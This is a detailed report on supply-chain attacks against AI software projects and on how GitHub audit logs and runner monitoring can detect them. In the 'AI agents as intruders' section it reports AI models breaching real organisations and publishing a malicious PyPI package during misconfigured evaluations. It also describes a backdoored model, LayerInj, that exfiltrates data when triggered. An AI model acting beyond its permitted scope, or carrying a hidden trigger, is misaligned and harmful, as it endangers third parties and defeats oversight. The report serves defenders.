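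The claim is almost certainly right if it is about the wider campaign. The compromised Trivy scanner had been stealing secrets from runners since 19 March, five days before the LiteLLM releases. Counting from 24 March leaves out those earlier victims.

The size of the archive weakly supports the same reading. OpenNET reported that LiteLLM had 3.5 million downloads in a day, or about 97,000 in 40 minutes. That is well below the archive's 434,000 files, and even below the number of runner dumps that Hudson Rock could match to companies, so some of the files might have come from Trivy. But the mismatch alone isn't enough to establish where the files came from, because one infected machine could have sent several files, especially with a version that ran every time Python started, and machines could have kept sending files after PyPI removed the package.

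OpenNET puts the uploads at 11:30 Moscow time (08:30 UTC), about two hours before the time in LiteLLM's notice. LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal, so its time is more reliable. Even if OpenNET were right, the exposure would grow by only about two hours, compared with the five days that Trivy adds.

Some of the stolen credentials still worked in August. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, confirmed that the data was genuine at several affected organisations. One large American technology company told him that it had changed all its secrets long before, but Xakep reports that Beaumont checked and found nearly all of them still valid. Aqua had made the same kind of mistake in March, and LiteLLM was about to suffer the consequences of a similar one.

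### LiteLLM's second attack, hour by hour

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, and this time the project's own pipeline built and signed it. The company released a root-cause report two days later. The timeline below follows that report as quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
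|---|---|
| 27 May | A LiteLLM developer commits a configuration file to a public repository. It contains the master key to a deployment of the company's Agent Platform. |
| Soon afterwards | The team notices, overwrites the commit and lists the exposed keys for revocation. Nobody revokes the master key. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. |
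| 10 October, 22:11 to 22:12 | The attacker commits to throwaway branches and runs workflows that collect the tokens of two engineers. |
| Minutes later | The attacker deletes the records of both runs. |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and makes the release pipeline take its source from a lookalike repository. |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 to PyPI. |
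| 11:46 | The malicious container images go out. |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs. |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version. |
| 14:20 | The last container tags stop pointing to malicious images. |

The key was public for a short time, but it was usable for 136 days before the attacker used it to enter the platform. Overwriting a commit removes it from a repository's visible history, but the old version can remain available to anyone who has its address, and The Hacker News linked to a copy of the file in October. Anyone could also have copied the key in the meantime. Only revoking the key would have made the copies useless. LiteLLM knew this in May, because it had put the key on the list, but it wrote in its report that "key revocation did not occur for the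 master key."

A branch is a parallel copy of a project's code that a developer can change without affecting the main version. The workflows of 10 October ran on branches the attacker had created for them, so the main code never changed. The two commits were about a minute apart. By the next morning, the run records were gone, and the branches would have looked like abandoned work to anyone who noticed them. LiteLLM later dated the events to the minute, so some other record must have survived.

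The attacker used these runs to steal credentials, and would also have learned from them that the stolen token could start workflows in LiteLLM's private systems and erase the records, and that nobody reacted. It is unknown whether the attacker wanted that information. The next recorded step came almost eleven days later.

The delay may have had to do with how LiteLLM approved its releases. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only on one device in the company's office approves it. An attacker with three stolen tokens and no access to the office could not have completed the second step. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the rule so that two engineers could send out bug fixes every day. Any engineer could then start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

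The timeline fits several explanations. An intruder with owner-level access could have been watching for the harder approval step to be removed. The timing could equally have been luck, or the attacker may have spent the eleven days preparing the malware and found on the day that the step was gone.

The last stage took 91 minutes from the first change to the pipeline. The altered workflow fetched its source from Berri-AI/litellm, whose name has one more hyphen than that of LiteLLM's own repository, BerriAI/litellm. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* notes that the official source for version 1.107.0 contained no malware. A reviewer comparing that source with the previous version would have found nothing, but the container image's build record listed the wrong repository, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

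Machluf's report came 27 minutes after the PyPI release, and PyPI quarantined the release 77 minutes later. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA. Within five hours, the attacker had begun testing victims' AWS credentials to find AI models that the credentials gave access to.

LiteLLM's first explanation of the theft was wrong. On the day of the attack, the company believed that someone had entered an internal LiteLLM deployment and taken the GitHub tokens from its logs. It had found an unexpected user account in that deployment. The explanation was plausible because LiteLLM had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include a user's GitHub token in a response in certain situations, and a deployment that logged responses would have stored the token. By 23 October the investigation had led instead to the Agent Platform and the key from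 May. LiteLLM (2026) left the first explanation online with a warning that parts of it were inaccurate, and named the later report as authoritative. Several news reports from the first two days still give the first explanation.

### Why the March repairs did not hold

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the March attack and published the first release through the new pipeline within a week. The changes addressed the weaknesses the company had found in March. Dholakia and Jaff describe most of these changes, and IT-Administrator also reports the approval account and the private repository from which releases ran.

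| Repair after March | What it guards against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions for outside tools in the pipeline | A poisoned update like Trivy's | The attacker did not need a poisoned tool |
| Separate environments for tests, scans and publishing | One bad step reading every secret | The attacker changed the release step itself |
| Trusted publishing in place of stored PyPI tokens | A thief uploading directly to PyPI | The real pipeline did the uploading |
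| Signed container images | Someone swapping an image after release | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Deletion of about 6,000 old branches | Attackers misusing forgotten branches | The attacker made new ones |
| Approval from an account tied to an office device | A remote thief releasing alone | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

Most of these measures make it harder to bypass the pipeline or corrupt it with a bad dependency. In October, the attacker used the pipeline itself, with the authority of the organisation's owner. Someone with that authority could switch off branch protection and rewrite the workflow, which is also why valid provenance did not help.

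LiteLLM's own timeline suggests that its controls were not very independent, although it wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The attacker used the master key to get the owner's token, and the owner's token to get those of the two engineers. Only the approval device was separate, because nobody could copy it from a server. If the rule had still been in force on 21 October, the tokens taken on 10 October would not have been enough to approve the release in the ordinary way. An owner might have been able to remove that rule as well, but the attempt would have been another change that somebody could notice.

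After the attack, LiteLLM began revoking every token for its internal systems and for the outside platforms it used. This addresses the original fault, provided the company revokes all of them this time. On 23 October it replaced the key used to sign its container images. On 15 November it announced that it had moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, which leaves no stored key to steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the pipeline would have obtained a valid signature in the usual way.

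### TanStack's cache, and what followed at Mistral AI and OpenAI

Between the two LiteLLM attacks, an attacker prepared a release of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, by tampering with its build cache. A build cache keeps files from one run of a pipeline so that later runs can reuse them. The attacker used TanStack's workflow for testing outsiders' pull requests to store altered files in a cache that the release workflow also read.

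According to TanStack, this happened on 11 May 2026, about eight hours before the malicious packages appeared on npm. The altered files sat in the cache until a maintainer merged a legitimate change. The merge started the release workflow, which loaded the files. As in the PyTorch research, the attack worked without anyone accepting the attacker's pull request. The maintainer could not have detected it by reviewing the change they merged, because the altered files were in the cache.

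The attacker had already put harmful files in the cache and needed only an ordinary release to activate them, so storing the cache was more like the start of the attack than a rehearsal for it. The eight hours also gave TanStack less chance to stop the attack than it might seem. Someone there would have had to ask why a test run for an outsider's pull request had written to a cache that releases depended on, and this was easy to miss because projects write to their caches all day.

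The campaign, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, spread well beyond TanStack. By LiteLLM's summary, it produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, which developers use to access the French company Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that package attributes the attack to TeamPCP and says Mistral AI "never released" version 2.4.6. The malware ran when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. It is well informed about the attack but has no first-hand knowledge of what happened inside Mistral.

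OpenAI was affected as a user of TanStack. It said the malware reached two employees' computers and took a limited set of credentials from source-code repositories those employees could access. The company replaced the certificates it uses to sign its applications, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps. The theft could have led to a second attack, in which someone signed malware as OpenAI, but the company reported no sign of this.

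The eight hours in TanStack's cache gave OpenAI and Mistral no practical warning because neither company had any reason to inspect the cache. Their own precursors began once the malware was running on a machine and reading credentials.

### A failed release in the GHAPPIER campaign

The September 2026 attack on an npm package for AI tools was part of a campaign that CloudSEK called GHAPPIER. The preparation was plainly visible in the project's history as a failed release and two quick edits that let the release workflow publish unattended.

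The SolarWinds intruders worked hard to avoid a failed build because they expected developers to investigate one. In the GHAPPIER case, a failed release did not stop the attack. Releases often fail in small projects because of an expired setting or a missing file, and maintainers usually fix the workflow and try again. An observer would have seen roughly the same sequence here. A maintainer, unlike an outsider, could have known that nobody on the project had been trying to release anything.

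None of the attackers in these cases needed more than a few hours for the final step, and most of their preparation was getting credentials that other people had failed to protect or cancel. The exception is LiteLLM's October intruder, who waited about a week. The attack on axios, a week after the first LiteLLM releases, also used a short burst of publishing.

### AI agents as intruders

The claim about HackerBot-Claw is doubtful because it depends on what an unknown operator wrote. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported that three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations that went back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 systems. This is much better evidence than the HackerBot-Claw claim that an AI agent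 can carry out the publishing step of a supply-chain attack, because the developer reported its own model's conduct against its own interest. It is not evidence that an agent chose to attack the public, since the models were being tested on their attacking skill and the tests' boundaries had failed. As with Birsan's packages, a stranger who found Mythos 5's package on the registry could not have told it from a criminal's.

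## What traces does preparation leave, and who can see them?

Most preparation leaves a record somewhere, but the people at risk often can't read it, or it expires before the attack. The table lists the traces each kind of preparation tends to leave. The periods in days are GitHub's defaults as of October 2026.

| Kind of preparation | Trace | Where it is recorded | Who can read it | How long it lasts by default |
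|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing insertion | A pull request or commit that nobody on the project can explain | Repository history | Anyone, if the repository is public | No expiry, unless someone rewrites the history |
| Testing insertion | A push with a stolen token | Audit log (Git events) | Organisation owners | 7 days |
| Testing detection | A release with almost nothing changed | Registry metadata | Anyone | As long as the registry lists the release |
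| Testing detection | The signature on that release | Public signing log | Anyone | Permanent by design |
| Mapping the target | Someone copies private repositories | Audit log (Git events) | Organisation owners | 7 days |
| Collecting credentials | A workflow run that nobody asked for | Run records and logs | Anyone who can read the repository | 90 days |
| Collecting credentials | A program on the runner opens key files and contacts an unfamiliar server | Process and network monitoring | Whoever installed the monitoring | No record unless someone installs it |
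| Collecting credentials | A new domain that will receive the stolen data | Domain registration records | Anyone | As long as the registration lasts |
| Building trust | A newcomer's patches and messages | Repository history and mailing lists | Anyone, if they are public | No expiry |
| Building trust | The project gives the newcomer more access | Audit log | Organisation owners | 180 days |

### Public traces and private ones

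Outsiders sometimes spot preparation before the project does. In September 2025 the security company GitGuardian investigated unusual activity in FastUUID, a Python package that LiteLLM depends on. Someone had used the maintainer's account to add a workflow called "Github Actions Security", which sent the project's PyPI token to an outside server. Nobody had yet used the token to publish a malicious version of FastUUID. According to OpenNET's *В ходе атаки GhostAction скомпрометировано 817 репозиториев на GitHub*, GitGuardian then found similar workflows in 816 other repositories. The campaign had exposed 3,325 secrets.

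The FastUUID commit was in a public repository where anyone could have read it, but that did not mean people were reading it. By the time OpenNET published its report, GitGuardian had sent out warnings and project owners had reverted about 100 of the malicious commits, but a GitHub search still found 671.

When an attacker studies the workflow files in a public repository, the maintainers get no record of who read them. This kind of mapping shows up in the project's own logs only when the attacker uses stolen access to reach something private.

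For private code, the main record is the audit log, GitHub's list of actions that affect an organisation. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* explains that each entry gives the account, action, repository, time and country, and optionally the IP address. Owners can also list everything done with a particular access token, but only they can open the log, so an engineer who suspects their token was stolen must ask an owner to check. Some companies group several organisations under one enterprise account, and GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* says that the enterprise's owners can view actions from all of them together.

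GitHub's audit log keeps events for 180 days, except for Git events, which it keeps for only seven. GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* gives pushing, pulling and cloning code as examples of Git events. These entries are the most likely to reveal someone copying private source code or pushing a trial commit. Exported copies of the log also leave out Git events started in a web browser or through GitHub's programming interface (API), so if an intruder merges a pull request on the website, the export contains no Git event for the change to the main branch.

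Companies that run GitHub's software on their own servers are better off here because, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, the audit log has no expiry date unless an enterprise owner sets one.

### Ninety days of run records

GitHub used to keep records of workflow runs for more than 400 days, whatever a project's settings. GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) announced that from 1 October 2026 these records would follow the same setting as logs and stored artefacts, which defaults to 90 days. The setting also covers the pass-or-fail checks attached to commits, including those that outside tools create. If a security scanner posted a warning about a commit as one of these checks, the warning now expires too.

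According to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*, private repositories can raise the retention limit to 400 days, but public ones can't go above 90. GitHub doesn't charge for storing run records, but it may charge for the much larger logs and artefacts. One setting covers all of them, so a private project that wants to keep run records for longer has to keep everything else for longer too. The alternative is to export the records before they expire.

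Keeping run records for ninety days is long enough for most of the attacks on AI software described above, whose preparation on the project's own systems took days or weeks. It is too short for an attack as slow as the one on SolarWinds, where 108 days passed between the last test injection and the first insertion of the real backdoor. If a public project on GitHub had the same gap today, the run records of the test would expire before the backdoor was inserted.

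### When an intruder deletes the run

An intruder can delete records before they expire. On GitHub, users with sufficient access can delete a finished run along with its log. IT-Administrator reports that the intruder in LiteLLM's October incident deleted the logs of both the staging and production workflows, which limited the evidence available to investigators.

The audit log may still contain a partial record of a deleted workflow run. GitHub (2021) added entries for creating, deleting, re-running and completing a run. Another entry, logged when GitHub prepares a job, lists the secrets that the runner received. After a theft, the project could use that list to decide which credentials to revoke first.

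Only customers on the Enterprise plan got these entries, and some were available only through the API. The web page and the exports included the deletion of a run but omitted its creation, its completion and the list of secrets. An owner who saw the deletion on the web page would therefore have to query the API to find out what the run could have stolen. The output of the run's steps can't be recovered from any of these entries.

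Copies that left GitHub before the deletion are more useful. An enterprise can stream its audit log to outside storage. A project can also set up a webhook, which sends a notice to the project's own server when a chosen event occurs. The intruder would have to break into that server as well to erase those notices. They could switch off the webhook first, but GitHub lists webhook changes among the events in the audit log.

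Other traces survive because they are kept in places the intruder doesn't control. A deleted run leaves a gap in the run numbers, as often happened in the November campaign. If the pipeline signed a release, the public signing log has an entry that nobody at the project can remove. The artefact may also contain a record of its own build, like the one in LiteLLM's container image that named the lookalike repository. But a run that only steals credentials signs and publishes nothing, so it leaves neither record. Both records usually date from the end of an attack, when the preparation is over.

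The theft takes place on the runner. A workflow's log contains what its steps print, so a step that reads a key and sends it away without printing anything may add nothing to the log. GitHub's own runners last only as long as the job, so investigators can examine process and network events afterwards only if monitoring software has already sent them elsewhere.

### Seven staged attacks

Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, tested how much of an attack such events would reveal. They staged seven supply-chain attacks on monitored computers and called the resulting dataset SynthChain. Two attacks used fake Python packages, two used npm packages, and one used a tampered installer, modelled on the 2023 attack on the phone-software company 3CX. The other two were a break-in through leftover CI/CD credentials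 and a backdoored AI model.

The researchers based every attack on documented cases, and in the first five they used real malicious samples where they could get them. They scheduled ordinary activity, such as web browsing, software updates and coding, at random around the attacks so that the harmful events would not stand out too easily. They collected about 590,000 events, covering 11 types of telemetry, from Windows and Linux machines and containers.

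To establish the ground truth, the researchers searched the log files by hand and marked every line that contained a known sign of the attack, such as a package name or the address of the attacker's server. They marked 2,919 lines, or roughly one in 200. In NPMEX, one of the npm attacks, they marked only 51 of 188,270 lines.

The researchers also labelled what the attacker did, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Some labels came directly from Mythic, the software they used to control the infected machines. The language model GPT-5.1 suggested techniques for the malicious code. Two researchers then independently removed suggestions that the code did not support and looked for techniques the model had missed. The scoring used only telemetry a defender could have had, not the attacker's own logs.

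The scoring used a coarser scheme of five possible steps: installing a package, logging in, downloading something, connecting to an outside server and sending data out. Each attack had three or four expected steps. The researchers wrote simple text-matching rules to find them and calculated

$$\text{step recall} = \frac{\text{expected steps found}}{\text{expected steps}}$$

A stricter score, reconstructability, multiplies this by the share of consecutive steps that are at most ten minutes apart. An attack whose steps are all found but are hours apart would therefore score badly.

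With all the telemetry available, the rules found 13 of 27 expected steps, or 48%. With only the best single source for each attack, chosen after the fact, they found 39%. A defender has to choose a source in advance, and the average across all the single sources was 26%.

The best pairs of sources found 64%, and Tan and colleagues report that combining two complementary sources improved reconstruction by a factor of about 1.6. That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of pairs, because the figure for pairs covers only three attacks while the figure for single sources covers six. The results below include only the three attacks that have both figures.

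| Telemetry | Steps found, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Operating-system audit records alone | 1 |
| Zeek, a network monitor, alone | 3 |
| Audit records and Zeek together | 4 |
| Best single source for each attack | 5 |
| Best pair for each attack | 7 |
| Every source | 7 |

On equal terms, then, the improvement is 1.4 times, which is still worthwhile but amounts to only two extra steps. The table also supports the study's more useful finding, that the choice of sources matters more than their number. A well-chosen pair did as well as all the sources together, and a poorly chosen pair did worse than one good source.

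### Why the rules lost the trail

Tan and colleagues describe three ways reconstruction failed. One is a missing-phase gap, where a whole step is missing from the reconstruction. In the Stegano attack, a fake Python package fetched an image containing hidden code, and the code opened a connection that the attacker used to steal data. The rules detected the installation but none of the later steps.

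An attribution break happens when the logs contain two events but nothing that ties them together. The malware in Starter, the other Python attack, set itself to run whenever the user logged in. System logs alone could not consistently link this to the later network traffic, because they did not record which program had opened which connection. The researchers examined eight links between steps across the seven attacks and could not trace an unbroken path of events for any of them. The timing was at least plausible for four of the links, and the gap for the other four ranged from 1.8 to 144.8 hours.

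The remaining problem is that traces can be ambiguous. In the 3CX attack, the installed software contacted outside machines, but the telemetry did not show how much data it sent or what the data was, so nobody could tell from those records whether it had stolen anything.

The researchers then checked by hand all 14 steps that the rules had missed under full telemetry. In ten, the evidence was there but the rules had failed to match it. The other four were ambiguous, and no step lacked evidence entirely. In Stegano, for example, the logs showed Python itself opening SSH connections, which normally come from a dedicated program, and receiving 119 times as much data as it sent. A human analyst would probably have found that strange.

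The figure of under 40% is therefore a lower bound, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. It depends at least as much on how cautious the rules were as on what the logs contain, and better rules might recover a good deal more from the same logs.

Of the 47 attacker actions the researchers listed, ten produced no marked line in any log. Nine were commands that ran only in memory, and encryption hid the other. All ten came after the attackers were inside, while they were searching for information and collecting files and credentials. The ten included the only action that counted as credential access. One case proves very little, but credential theft is the kind of preparation a defender would most like to see on a runner.

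### The CI/CD attack

Of the seven scenarios, the CI/CD one, CloudEX, most resembles the attacks on LiteLLM. In it, the attacker logged in to an exposed cloud service, found leftover CI/CD credentials, used them to reach an internal artefact store and altered an artefact. A later build ran the altered artefact.

The rules recovered only the login, one of the four expected steps, and adding more telemetry did not help. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to their incomplete collection of the cloud service's identity and API logs. But their manual check found evidence of the download and the outside connection in the Windows events they already had, which the rules had missed. The incomplete cloud logs may therefore explain only part of the failure.

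The scoring scheme is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in preparation. The five steps leave out the two events a defender would most want to notice, finding leftover credentials and altering an artefact, so a perfect score on CloudEX would not have shown that anyone could detect them.

### The backdoored model

In LayerInj, the other AI-related scenario, a containerised service loaded a tampered model. The model worked normally until it received a particular class of input. It then opened a connection to the attacker, who took data through that connection.

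The network monitor Suricata alone was enough to recover two of the three expected steps, the connection and the theft. The rules missed the download of the model, although Zeek had recorded the file transfer. Adding every other source recovered no more of the expected steps and may have introduced false ones. According to an appendix to the study, half of the steps the rules then reported did not belong to the attack. This contradicts the main results, which give full telemetry perfect precision, meaning no false steps. The appendix is probably more reliable because it names the extra steps, a login and an installation.

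Both recovered steps happened after the trigger. The researchers note that until such a backdoor is triggered, the operating system may show only a model answering requests. LayerInj was also an easier case because its backdoor used the network. If a backdoor only changed a model's answers, Suricata would have no connection to detect.

### Reconstruction is not warning

SynthChain stages whole attacks, but most of the steps it scores come after the compromise. Tan and colleagues deliberately left out general reconnaissance and takeovers of registry accounts. None of the seven attacks includes a harmless trial release or a contributor who slowly earns trust. The telemetry comes from the victims' machines and does not include the repository audit logs or registry metadata where such preparation would appear. The study measures how well a defender could reconstruct an attack afterward, without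 testing whether anyone could have detected it in advance.

In a side experiment, Tan and colleagues searched only for the opening steps of an attack and flagged 74 stretches of harmless activity along with 71 that belonged to attacks. Requiring signs of later steps as well cut the harmless stretches to 21, and all seven attacks still appeared among those flagged. They present this as a rough count of how much an analyst would have to sift through, not as a test of a detector. It suggests that context can remove many false alarms, but here the context came from later steps in the attack, so a defender would have had to wait for those steps to happen.

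## How do monitoring systems decide that a build or release is abnormal?

A monitoring system uses telemetry to decide whether to alert someone. Fixed rules match events against a list, baselines compare a runner's current activity with its past activity, and statistical scores measure how rare an event is. Graph detectors examine how events connect, and decoy credentials raise an alarm when a thief uses them.

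In March 2025, a baseline exposed an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made GitHub action that lists the files a change has touched. The attackers had been at work for three months by then. Their earlier steps are a useful test of all five methods, because each would have caught some of those steps and missed others.

### From SpotBugs to tj-actions

In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), Gil, Hahami and colleagues at Unit 42 traced the attack to SpotBugs, an open-source tool that finds bugs in Java code. On 28 November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer added their own access token to a workflow they were having trouble with. The workflow gave strangers' pull requests access to its secrets, and on 6 December an attacker opened a pull request that took the token. Unit 42 dates the start of the attack to November, but the only November event in its timeline is the maintainer's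 own change.

The attackers then did nothing visible until March.

| Time in March 2025 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March, 20:04 | A Coinbase developer adds a workflow to a project called agentkit. It uses version 39 of tj-actions/changed-files. |
| 11 March, 10:50 | The attacker uses the SpotBugs token to invite a throwaway account to the project. |
| 11 March, 10:52 | The account pushes a branch and deletes it one second later. The push starts a workflow that steals the repository's secrets, including the token of a maintainer of reviewdog, another open-source project. |
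| 11 March, 17:06 to 18:17 | A second throwaway account copies two reviewdog repositories and prepares malicious commits in the copies. |
| 11 March, 18:42 to 20:31 | The attacker points a reviewdog version tag at malicious code, then points it back. The build system of tj-actions runs that code and leaks a token that can write to tj-actions. |
| 12 to 13 March | A third account practises creating and deleting version tags in its own copy of tj-actions. |
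| 14 March, 15:10 | Agentkit's workflow runs a version of the action made for Coinbase and leaks a token that can write to agentkit. |
| 14 March, 16:37 | A Coinbase maintainer deletes the workflow after a warning from an outside researcher. |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker points all the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files at malicious code. |

Coinbase is a cryptocurrency exchange, and agentkit is its toolkit for letting AI agents act on blockchains. Gil and colleagues think the attackers wanted to use agentkit to reach further victims. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Wiz also concluded that Coinbase was the original target. Coinbase said the attack did no damage.

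The attackers became active again four days after agentkit began using the action. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attackers waited three months because they were watching for a valuable project to depend on it. The only evidence for this is that the dates are close.

The practice with tags was a rehearsal for the step that came two days later. It took place in a fork, a copy of a repository under someone else's account, so the real project did not change. The fork was public while it existed, but popular projects have many forks and their maintainers have little reason to inspect them.

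The attack on other users of the changed-files GitHub action began 20 minutes after Coinbase removed its workflow. More than 23,000 repositories used the action. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 tags redirected to altered code. At each project's next build, that code printed secrets from the runner's memory in the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

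StepSecurity, which sells a runner monitor called Harden-Runner, detected the attack the same day. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reports that the monitor flagged a connection to an address the workflows did not normally contact. The altered action had fetched a script from that address, a GitHub service where users post snippets of text and code. StepSecurity found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to another server, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. Harden-Runner had therefore detected the download of the attacker's tool, and it would have had no new connection to flag if the action had already contained the whole program.

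More than 200 repositories had their secrets exposed, according to SC Media's *Exposed SpotBugs token caused GitHub supply chain intrusion, report finds*. That is about 1% of those that used the action. Gil and colleagues could not explain why the attackers, who had hidden carefully, then printed stolen secrets in public.

### Fixed rules on sensitive changes

A fixed rule doesn't require data on past builds or releases. The security team lists changes that could put a release at risk, such as a new event that starts a workflow, the removal of branch protection, or a release without a second person's approval. The system compares each audit log entry with the list, and if it finds a match, it sends an alert or blocks the change. Such rules would have matched the branch protection override at LiteLLM in October 2026 and the GHAPPIER attacker's workflow edits.

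A scanner can also apply rules to workflow files before anything runs. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes the risks in such files, including outside actions whose code can change and permissions so broad that one compromised step can write to the repository. Agentkit's workflow had both faults, since it referred to the action by a movable tag and could write to everything in the repository. The SpotBugs workflow gave strangers' code access to secrets, another known mistake. A scanner could have reported all three faults before the attacks. Practitioners at the 2025 industry summit that Lin and colleagues summarised mentioned two such scanners, GitHub's CodeQL and the open-source zizmor.

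A scanner finds weaknesses, which are not evidence of an intruder. A rule on the audit log comes closer to detecting one, if the log records the event. Gil and colleagues found that GitHub's audit log did not record tag changes for organisations on the free plan. The attackers' main technique at both reviewdog and tj-actions was to move tags, so a rule that read only that log would have missed it.

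Fixed rules also miss any change that nobody thought to list. When a rule does match, it can't distinguish an owner who switches off branch protection to fix an urgent bug from a thief who does it with the owner's token.

### Baselines of what a runner normally does

A workflow tends to install the same tools, contact the same servers and write to the same folders every time, so its past runs can serve as a baseline. Harden-Runner records the network destinations, processes and files for each job. Once it has enough history, it alerts on anything new. A team can also switch it to a blocking mode, which lets a job contact only destinations on an approved list.

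Detection begins after 100 runs by default, according to StepSecurity's *Anomaly Detection*, although a team can choose a number of days instead. StepSecurity's *Baseline* defines a job's network activity as stable after 100 runs without a new destination, and unstable if the job's list of destinations has changed within the last 50 runs. The system also keeps lists for whole repositories and organisations, so it can flag a destination that very few of an organisation's jobs contact.

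A monitor that looks for new destinations can miss an attack if it treats every address under a domain as the same destination. The address that exposed the tj-actions attack in March 2025 belonged to GitHub and ended in githubusercontent.com, like many addresses that workflows contact legitimately. A team that had approved the whole domain would have seen nothing unusual. *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to release-assets.githubusercontent.com Across Multiple Customers* (Akhigbe, 2025) points out that any new address under that domain can be abused.

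A network baseline can detect little when an attacker uses only familiar services. The malicious workflow at SpotBugs encrypted the secrets and stored them on GitHub as an artefact of the run, which the attacker could download later. Workflows routinely store artefacts there. A list of processes and files might have revealed more, but the clearest sign was in the repository, where a new member pushed a new workflow two minutes after joining the project. A fixed rule for repository events could have caught this.

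### Scoring how surprising a run is

A simple baseline treats every new destination as equally suspicious. Statistical scoring rates each feature of a run by how rare it has been and adds up the scores, so several slightly odd features can trigger an alert together.

Suppose a workflow has run 2,000 times and has never contacted a certain server. An estimated probability of zero would be too confident, since a workflow can change for good reasons. A common correction, called Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary runs, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not:

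$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{2{,}000 + 2} = \frac{1}{2{,}002}$$

The surprise of an event, measured in bits, is the negative logarithm of its probability to base 2:

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{2{,}002}\right) \approx 11 \text{ bits}$$

Each extra bit means the event is half as likely. Eleven bits is about as surprising as eleven heads in a row from a fair coin. The table scores an invented run in which the workflow contacts this server in the middle of the night.

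| Feature of the run | Earlier runs with this feature | Estimated probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contacts the new server | 0 | 1/2,002 | 11.0 |
| It starts between 3 and 4 a.m. | 40 | 41/2,002 | 5.6 |
| Someone starts it by hand | 500 | 501/2,002 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 18.6 |

To set a threshold, the team scores past runs in the same way and counts how many alarms each possible threshold would have caused. If two of the 2,000 earlier runs scored more than 15 bits, a threshold of 15 would produce about one alarm per 1,000 ordinary runs, or one every five days for a team with 200 runs a day. The night-time run would be well above this threshold.

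A run that contacted the same server during the day might not trigger an alert. If 200 earlier runs started in the same hour, the time adds only 3.3 bits, and an ordinary start after a push might add 0.4. The total is 14.7, which is below the threshold. In the tj-actions attack, workflows started in the usual way and then contacted one new address. This threshold could have missed them, even though a plain list of known destinations caught them. A team can avoid this by alerting separately on any single feature that is rare enough.

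Adding the scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the features are independent. If they are, a total of 18.6 bits means a chance of about 1 in 390,000. But features of a build are often related. Suppose a developer introduces a new build tool. The runner starts an unfamiliar program, which adds 11 bits, and the program contacts an unfamiliar server, which adds another 11. The total is 22 bits, or about 1 in 4 million, so the harmless new tool looks more suspicious than the night-time run.

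The correct sum asks how surprising the server is given that the program is new:

$$-\log_2 P(\text{program}) - \log_2 P(\text{server} \mid \text{program})$$

If half of all new programs contact a new server, the second term is 1 bit and the total is 12 bits. To estimate this term, a team needs enough past examples of new programs, which a stable workflow may not have. The team could also count the related features as one.

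Even the first 11 bits may be too high. The number of servers the workflow has never contacted is unlimited, and they can't all have a probability of 1/2,002. A more sensible estimate would use how often the workflow contacts any server for the first time. If that happened in 10 of the 2,000 runs, the estimate is 11/2,002, or about 7.5 bits. However carefully the team calculates the score, it measures only rarity, so a thief's server and a new download site can score the same.

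### Anomalicious and the scoring of commits

*Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach for commits. The tool looks for suspicious commits using only the commit history and other information from GitHub, without reading the code.

The tool first calculates what is usual for the repository and for each contributor, including how many lines they add and how many files they change. It treats any value more than two standard deviations from the average as an outlier. It then applies up to seven rules to each commit. These check, for example, whether the commit changes sensitive files such as build settings, whether the author has worked on those files before, and whether the author has enough history in the project to be trusted. The tool flags the commit if the proportion of broken rules reaches a threshold.

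Gonzalez and colleagues ran two experiments with different thresholds.

| | Repositories with no known malicious commits | Repositories with a known malicious commit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of repositories | 100 | 15 |
| Share of rules a commit had to break | 50% | 33% |
| Malicious commits found | Does not apply | 8 of 15 |
| Repositories where the tool flagged under 1% of commits | 56 of 100 | 4 of 15 |
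| Repositories where it flagged under 5% | 99 of 100 | 7 of 15 |

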